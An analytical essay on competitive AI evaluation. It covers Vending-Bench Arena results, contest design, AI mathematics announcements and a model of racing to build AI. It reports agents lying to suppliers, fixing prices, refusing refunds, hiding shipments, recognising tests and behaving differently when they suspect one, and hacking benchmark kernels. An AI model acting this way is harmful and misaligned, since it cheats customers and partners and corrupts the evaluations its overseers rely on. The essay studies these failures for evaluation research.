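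Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times but decided against it each time. Neither of its rivals colluded either, so Opus 5.5 probably faced less temptation than Opus 5 had. All three models were less scrupulous with suppliers and customers. Opus 5.5 refused refunds, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

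Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This is a sensible precaution because models often misremember prices, but it excludes deliberate lies that left neither kind of evidence.

### Who won in July?

Press reports disagreed about who won the July games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) put Opus 5 first with an average of $11,182. TechRepublic wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had won.

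The $11,182 is Opus 5's average from running a vending machine alone. It matches the $11,181.87 on Andon Labs' single-player leaderboard, where Sol has $9,619. In the Arena, Sol came first by about $400, according to the balances in TechFeed.

Refunds were too small to decide the order, but the mix-up may lead readers to conclude that Opus 5 won by refunding less. Over the six games, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655. The difference is about $108 a game, or 1.5% of Opus 5's final balance. If the reported balances are averages over the same six games and Opus 5 had paid as much as Sol, Sol would have won by about $500 instead of $400.

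An agent that counts only money would still have reason to refuse refunds. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and had no clear penalty.

### Did misconduct pay?

Some individual lies clearly saved money. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. The competing supplier matched the invented price. At that price, an agent buying 1,000 cans saves $350.

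When whole models are compared, however, those that misbehaved more did not always earn more. In the single-player version, GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. GPT-6 Sol lied and came second with $14,428. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without deceiving suppliers, while Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its games and finished last. Grok 4.7, which misbehaved in more ways than its two rivals, also came last, though only $164 behind Opus 5.5.

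The main counterevidence is Opus 4.8, which behaved better than earlier models and earned less. Andon Labs titled its report "Better Alignment, Worse Performance" but traced the lower earnings to poor business decisions rather than honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", more than Opus 4.6 had earned in an average year. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, often left its machine mostly empty, and refused to lower the price of a Coke that had stopped selling.

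A memory problem may explain some of this. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did one setting lower, so it had to compress its notes on earlier events more than twice as often. It did much better at the lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. As part of the explanation, a post that Backlist reproduces also cites Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8, in which the model coped poorly with agents that tried to exploit it.

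A model that expects others to tell the truth may be slower to lie and also slower to spot a scam. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra played fairly and still got good results, so an honest model doesn't have to be easy to cheat.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of misconduct, because the models also differ in how well they negotiate, plan and keep their machines stocked. A better test would be to run the same model many times and, in half of the runs, add a sentence to its instructions that forbids false statements and price-fixing. The difference in final balances between the two halves would then show how much money the model loses by being honest. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 in fees, so fifty runs would cost around $5,200.

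### What the rivals add

Cartels and broken truces can appear only in the Arena, because they require other agents. But the models also lied to suppliers and refused refunds when they had no competitors. Opus 5.5 invented the $1.00 soda price in a solo run. In another solo run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7, also playing alone, asked a wholesaler whose real price was $2.55 to match $2.45, then told another supplier that it paid $2.45. A score that counts only money therefore seems enough to produce this kind of deception, just as an automatic score for speed was enough to produce hacked GPU kernels without a public contest.

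Rivalry might still make deception more common. Andon Labs could check this by counting lies per hundred supplier emails for the same model in both versions of the benchmark, but its reports give examples and overall descriptions, not such rates.

The effect on earnings is easier to see.

| Model | Average alone | Arena balance | Arena as share of solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
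| Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |

Every model earned less when rivals operated nearby, as expected when customers can go to a cheaper machine. Earnings fell by the largest share for Opus 5, which colluded in every game, and by the smallest share for Opus 5.5, which never colluded. These results give no sign that collusion protected Opus 5's profits, but they don't show that it reduced them either, because the two models faced different opponents.

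The models' ranking also changed in competition. GPT-5.6 Sol earned less than Opus 5 when each ran alone but more in the Arena, as did GPT-5.5 compared with Opus 4.7. Opus 5.5 trailed Grok 4.7 in solo runs but finished just ahead of it in the Arena. Some of these reversals may be chance, because the gaps are small and each average comes from only a handful of runs. Winning three of four games is weak evidence that GPT-6 Sol is better than its competitors, because if three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of four games about a third of the time. Its $2,400 lead in the Arena and its high solo score are stronger evidence.

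### When the model suspects a test

The agents often wrote that they were in a simulation, and this affected their behaviour in at least three ways.

Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Early in one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but it later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

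Opus 4.8 sometimes drew the opposite conclusion, and turned down one price agreement as risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs thought it refused more to avoid punishment within the simulation than for ethical reasons, which an earlier Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.5, had given more often. If Andon Labs is right, Opus 4.8 behaved well partly because it hadn't been told that management would never act. Andon Labs could test this by having management fine colluders in a random half of the games and telling the agents so at the start.

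In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 became suspicious of almost everyone. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports, citing Andon Labs, that the model recognised the test and recalled the paper about it. It also recalled that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and came 12th.

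This is a form of leakage, but it seems to have helped the model little. Its suspicions were also partly correct, because the simulation contains dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. Fable 5.1 had averaged only $5,422, so this line of models was already weak at the task, which may also help explain the poor result.

A model may therefore perform and behave differently in the Arena than it would in a business it believed to be real. This bias could go in either direction, which makes it hard to correct for.

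### Is it only a game?

The instruction to maximise profit can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because models with the same goal behaved very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol paid about 77 times as much in refunds as Opus 5 in the same games. One could still object that Andon Labs asks for profit and then complains about how the agents get it, since an agent told that only its bank balance counts has some reason to treat refunds as a pure loss. But a real business owner might give an agent a similar instruction without meaning that it should cheat customers.

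Bluffing is harder to judge, because professional buyers also exaggerate their other offers and bluffing is an accepted part of games like poker. Andon Labs considers asking for a low price normal negotiation, but objects to citing a price history that does not exist, even though many human buyers do this too. Keeping goods without paying or ignoring a customer who is owed money is less like bluffing, since neither is part of a negotiation.

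The objection has more force for price-fixing. Andon Labs says that agents may collaborate and trade, and Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed agents to coordinate prices by message. A cartel there breaks no rule of the contest, just as the simulated racing car breaks none when it shoves its rivals off the track. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. The results therefore show that knowing the law did not reliably stop a model from proposing to fix prices, but they don't show that it would break the law where the law applied.

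The defence that nobody gets hurt in a simulation is weaker. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. If the model had lied and colluded only because nothing in a simulation counts, it would have had no reason to refuse the fraud. Andon Labs speculated that the model avoided whatever was easiest to detect, and warned against reading too much into one evaluation.

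### What the developers found

Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 5 and the Arena results sound very different, but they can both be true. TechFeed reports that in July, five days before news of the cartels spread, the company described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. A model can be the least deceptive of several and still deceive often, and agents that openly agree on a price with each other are colluding but not necessarily lying.

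OpenAI's account of its best model fits Andon Labs' findings more closely. *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra OpenAI's most aligned model and describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Astra did so in 0% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so in 48%. Yet in the Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol was the agent that paid refunds and broke few truces. Overstepping limits and mistreating customers seem to be separate faults, so a good result on one test is limited evidence about the other. Astra's good result also does not carry over to its sibling GPT-6 Sol, which was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers.

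Andon Labs is a more independent judge of these companies' models than the companies themselves, but Futurism notes that it worked with Anthropic on an earlier vending experiment. Its posts also rely heavily on quotations from the models' reasoning, and the most quotable lines are unlikely to be typical. The counts of games, cartels and refunds are better evidence, and they would be more useful if Andon Labs published every log.

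In Andon Labs' newest contest, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models run businesses they invent in the real world instead of a simulator, and compete on profit. An agent that refuses a refund therefore keeps a real customer's money. Listings in December 2026 included Santa Picked Up, which had four sales and a loss of $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which had two sales and a loss of $503.

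## Competition as a way to evaluate frontier AI

Models may become familiar with any test that stays in use for long, as Fable 5.2 did with Vending-Bench, because AI companies train them on text from across the internet. Sculley and colleagues argue that contests with new tasks are the best solution. They want researchers to treat the methods of AI competitions as the gold standard for evaluating generative AI (models that produce text, images or code).

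### The case for contests

In traditional machine learning, researchers drew training examples and test examples from the same pool. A spam filter only had to do well on emails similar to those it had learned from. People expect a language model to also handle tasks unlike anything in its training data. A published set of questions can't test this for long. Every major language model that Sculley and colleagues had tried had learned the contents of Kaggle's standard test data in detail, so a high score could reflect memorization instead of skill.

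Sculley and colleagues propose a strict rule of thumb: treat a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet. Under this rule, nobody can rerun last year's test and trust the result. Researchers therefore have to choose between a test that others can reproduce exactly and one that entrants can't have seen. Sculley and colleagues choose the unseen test and recommend that others repeat the procedure with new questions.

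A contest suits this approach because thousands of teams can attempt the same new task during the same period. If one laboratory tested its model in January and another in June, the later model might have trained on discussions of the questions. Kaggle can also run entries on computers with no network access, so the hidden data never reach the entrants. Its organisers have years of practice at stopping deliberate cheating, and the same precautions help prevent accidental leaks.

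The alternatives to competitions all have weaknesses. The owners of private question sets must still send their questions to the AI companies' servers and trust the companies not to keep them. LiveBench, a test that adds questions every week, takes them from recent news and papers that are already online, so models may have seen the material. Chatbot Arena's visitors constantly supply new questions, but they can't judge specialised work that takes days to check.

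The authors worked at Kaggle, a subsidiary of Google, which develops its own frontier models, so they had an interest in the conclusion. Their argument about leakage, though, would apply equally to a contest on any other site. They also admitted that a competition can go wrong in more ways than it can go right.

### Answers that do not exist yet

The most secure contest designs use answers that nobody has when entries close. In CAFA 5, a Kaggle contest, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do. Biologists knew the proteins' sequences but had not yet determined their functions in the laboratory. After entries closed, the organisers waited months for new findings and scored the predictions against them.

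The Konwinski Prize tests whether AI models can fix real software bugs. Its organisers freeze the submitted models for three months, then test them on bugs that programmers reported on GitHub during that time. In the WSDM Cup, teams predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and the organisers scored them on conversations collected after the deadline. The AI Mathematical Olympiad used problems that mathematicians had written for it. The answers already existed when teams submitted their models, so the competition relied on the few people who knew them to keep them secret.

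Waiting means that a model frozen for three months may be out of date when its score arrives. The new data must also come from a source that entrants can't influence. Otherwise, a team could report easy faults on GitHub that its own model was good at fixing. Some people also sometimes know the answers before publication, since a biologist may finish an experiment months before the paper appears.

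A bigger obstacle for frontier AI is that Kaggle needs a copy of a model to isolate it, and a company that sells access to its best model is unlikely to provide one. If the organisers send the questions to the company's servers instead, they can use each question only once and have to test every company's model at about the same time.

Some problems avoid this difficulty because nobody knows a solution but a computer can check one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists several on its *FrontierMath* open problems page, each with a program that verifies proposed solutions, and sells access to these verifiers. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Finding one is very hard, but a program can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. Repeated submissions can't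 inflate the result, because a correct grid is correct however many attempts came before it, so the remaining risk is a bug in the verifier.

### What a rank leaves out

A ranking shows which entrant did best, but not whether any of them is safe. If five AI agents delete customers' files in 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% of jobs, the agent with the 2% rate wins a safety contest but is still unfit for use. Organisers can partly address this by publishing the failure rates along with the ranking. Sculley and colleagues' designs are not limited to measuring skill, so a contest could also use fresh tasks to count unauthorised actions. Rare failures would still be hard to find, because a model that does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of completing 100 test runs without a fault.

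Entrants also show their best attempt rather than their typical one. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Competition results are useful for judging whether a model could ever do something dangerous, such as breaking into a power company's network, because a contest gives developers a strong reason to find out what their model can do. However, a company would have a reason to hold back if it expected a high score to bring restrictions. Best attempts are also not enough for a customer who wants reliability, who needs the average result, or for a safety assessor, who needs the worst ones.

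Finally, winning may become the goal. Sculley and colleagues reply that organisers have strong incentives to choose a measure that matters to them. In the OpenVaccine contest, teams took four weeks to achieve a 25% improvement in predictions of how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade. The organisers then found that the winning methods also worked on much longer RNA sequences that had not been in the contest. This is good evidence for contests whose sponsor plans to use the result, but weaker evidence for contests that companies enter mainly to show how strong their models are.

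Sculley and colleagues also accepted that performance in real use makes independent tests unnecessary for highly specialised applications, but argued that without controlled comparisons, researchers would lose shared knowledge of why models do well or badly. A contest can therefore supplement a company's records of failures in use without replacing them.

### Laboratories at the Mathematical Olympiad

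The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students from more than 100 countries. As Scientific American explains, contestants get three problems a day for two days and must write full proofs, with each problem worth seven points. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard. Three former medallists, whom OpenAI had asked to mark the model's work, found that it had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, whose work the Olympiad's own coordinators had marked.

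The Olympiad had several of the features that Sculley and colleagues recommend. The problems were new, everyone faced the same ones, and a proof leaves little room for a lucky guess. But unlike an ordinary contestant, a company could have withheld a bad result. The scores also don't show how much computing power each model used or how many solutions it discarded.

Both models scored 35, so the result could not show which was better. Every contestant who scores at or above a cutoff gets a gold medal, so neither company had to beat the other to claim a gold-medal score, but each still had a reason to announce its result first.

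### The race for famous problems

The laboratories then turned to problems that no human had solved. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) says the company evaluates its models on open research problems during development. In May, while testing an unreleased model, the company had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an employee asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where a certain function equals zero. Claude failed to settle it, but proved that at least 67.2% of these points obey the hypothesis, up from the previous 41.6%. Anthropic reported both the failure and the advance, although few people would have expected Claude to succeed.

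In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, described "a competition to the death" in which the AI companies used mathematics to attract investment. Anthropic and the owner of xAI were then preparing to list on the stock market.

In September, the rivalry turned into an open dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a major advance on related questions on 7 September. The next day, OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved the problem in 88 hours. OpenAI had no plans to claim the problem's $1 million prize, which suggests that money was not its motive.

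Buckmaster said OpenAI had stepped up its effort only after hearing of his team's progress. He had also used OpenAI's coding tool on unpublished drafts, and suspected that the model had learned from them. OpenAI denied this but conceded it could not completely rule out an indirect role for user data in training. If the model did learn from the drafts, the test had leaked even though nobody had published a solution. In a refereed contest, both sides would have had the same deadline, and the organiser could have inspected the logs.

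The result also shows that a headline reveals little about typical performance. 홍 (2026), in *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*, reports that thousands of agents worked on the problem at once, exchanging 2.7 million messages and using about 130 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls autonomous results of this kind an existence proof, which shows that AI can make important contributions but leaves several questions open. One way to answer some of them is to give every model the same list of problems, graded beforehand by importance.

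### The Fields Medal winners object

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss, simplify and eventually teach. The signatories called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also complained that companies rushed out solutions without proper explanations or credit to earlier work.

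This is an example of Goodhart's law. Solutions were a good measure of understanding when only people could produce them, because people had to understand a problem before they could solve it. A company can now train a model to produce more solutions without adding to anyone's understanding. One signatory, Stanislav Smirnov, told 中国新闻周刊 that friends had compared mathematicians to labourers complaining about excavators. He preferred to imagine the excavator at an archaeological site, where it works faster but may destroy what slower workers would have preserved. He also found it understandable that companies tested their models on mathematics, because the models had become so strong that suitable tests were hard to find.

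By 22 September, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Terence Tao's signature was notable because he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

Not everyone agreed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply that Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher, posted under his own name. He pointed out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and saw machine-checked proofs as an extension of this. In the other reply, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agreed that understanding matters most but noted that universities have long rewarded people for how many papers they publish. His point makes it harder to blame every rushed announcement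 on rivalry between AI companies, because academics compete with each other too.

### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with nine unpaid members. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledged that the companies could ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. Hairer had signed the declaration, but another member, Timothy Gowers, had not (Gowers, 2026, *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*).

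On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the model behind the Navier–Stokes result had solved more than 100 other open problems. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published eight days later, drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. AGMAI first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If companies continued, AGMAI asked them to publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost, explain how they chose the problems, and report how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

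OpenAI followed some of this advice on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers fell into 372 groups and that the model had received about 4,000 problems. The success rate was about 9% if each group represents one solved problem, or about 18% if each paper does. The rate matters because a developer could announce 40 results even if its model solved only 1% of 4,000 problems.

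The release also showed more typical use of the model, which took far less effort than OpenAI had put into Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimated that the average result had taken the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot. Dent's (2026) *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

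OpenAI did not follow AGMAI's main request, saying it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics so that it could build better tools for scientists. In its *Statements* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians had launched in September, accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of the advice. Later that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its new manuscripts a form of "raw research data". It had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

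On 20 November, ten weeks after the declaration, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AHM (2026) objected that no human could claim to understand it. Criticism from thousands of mathematicians seems to have changed how OpenAI reported its results, but neither company stopped pursuing famous problems.

### A model of developers who trade safety for speed

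Mathematicians lost time and credit in these contests, but a race to build powerful AI could do much more harm. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled this danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

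A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The result depends on what the teams know. In equilibrium, their safety levels are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

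- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ / (ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (1 + (n − 1)e).
- If every capability is public, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In the public case, the second team could overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it an average payoff of just below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader is therefore secure as long as s is no more than Δ / e. A narrower lead (smaller Δ) or a more bitter rivalry (larger e) lowers this limit, so the leader has to take more risk to stay ahead.

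The table gives the average probability of disaster implied by these formulas when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in every case in the table, and so does going from two teams to five. A larger μ lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, full enmity and no information, doubling μ to 2 reduces the risk from 50% to zero. Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk too, because the best team in a larger field is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions. If enmity is 0.1 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from about 39% to 37.5%.

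Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. In their model, teams that know nothing are always the safest, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the rows with an enmity of 0.5. A public leaderboard might therefore make a race more dangerous by showing companies how close their rivals are. But governments and customers can also use it to learn what the AI systems can do, a benefit that the model leaves out.

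### How a market race differs from a contest

A competition organiser can set a deadline, inspect every entry and disqualify a team that breaks the rules. In the AI market, companies decide which tests to report and when, and AGMAI could only advise them. A team that loses a robot race only misses out on the prize, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model an unsafe winner harms everyone, including the losers. There is also no organiser who can cap the prize in the AI market.

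In other respects, the real market is less dangerous than the model suggests. The model assumes a single decisive winner, but several AI companies have many customers, so the gap between first and second place may be smaller. Companies also release many AI systems, so they can learn from failures and share safety methods, and they may lose customers after an accident. Extra safety work may even make a product more useful. The model shows how competition could lead sensible developers to take risks they would all prefer to avoid, but its percentages are not forecasts.

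### Design options for frontier contests

Organisers have already tried versions of the main safeguards, mostly in contests with lower stakes.

| Option | Where organisers or companies tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test before entry | DARPA's Urban Challenge | DARPA admitted 11 of 35 teams, but two cars tuned for the qualifying test later collided |
| Penalty for unsafe behaviour | Sony's training of GT Sophy | The agent drove roughly without it and timidly when it was too high |
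| Prize for everyone above a threshold | Olympiad gold medals | Two AI companies reached the standard, but the scores did not separate them |
| Publication of all attempts | OpenAI's October release, in part | Readers could estimate a success rate |
| Audits | GPU MODE's kernel contests | Detected hacks fell from 3.45% to 0.37% of entries |
| Repeated trials | Vending-Bench Arena, with four to six games | Too few to establish a reliable order |

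In the racing model, a safety test before entry prevents teams from gaining an advantage by cutting safety below the required level. If every team must keep s at 0.9 or above, they all give up about the same amount of speed, and the most capable team can still win. This requires a referee who can measure safety beforehand, and it works only if all the serious competitors take part. To show with 95% confidence that an agent takes a forbidden action in fewer than 0.1% of runs, the referee would need about 3,000 runs in which the agent never takes that action. The runs should also resemble real work closely enough that the agent does not recognise a test.

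Penalties suit common, minor faults, but organisers have to set them at the right level. If an invented quote saves a Vending-Bench agent $350, as in the earlier soda example, a $100 deduction for each lie would still leave lying more profitable than honesty. If the organisers caught half of all lies, the deduction would have to be more than $700.

A threshold prize removes the reason to beat a rival by a small margin. It would suit a government that wants several dependable systems and doesn't need to know which is best. But as the example with scores of 10 and 14 showed, a threshold that no safe entry can reach makes everyone gamble. The Olympiad announcements also suggest that companies may still compete to reach the threshold first.

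Publication works only if organisers know about each attempt before its result. They could require laboratories to register attempts in advance, as medical researchers register clinical trials. Otherwise, a company can leave out its failures without anyone noticing. Organisers should usually withhold the details until entries close, because agents may copy a successful cheat, as Vaid found.

Audits deter cheating only if the chance of discovery or the punishment is large enough. Suppose a laboratory has a 25% chance of winning a $1 million prize honestly and a 50% chance with a hidden shortcut. If disqualification is the only penalty, auditors must catch more than half of the shortcuts for honesty to earn more on average. If they catch only 20%, cheating earns $400,000 on average and honesty earns $250,000, so they would also need to impose a fine of more than $750,000.

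Repeated trials are much cheaper for AI models than for the robots in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, whose organisers wished for ten or more runs per team. If one agent beats another in 60% of games, researchers need about 200 games for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is not luck. They also need many different tasks, because repeating one task 200 times shows how consistently a model does that task but not how well it would do on other tasks.
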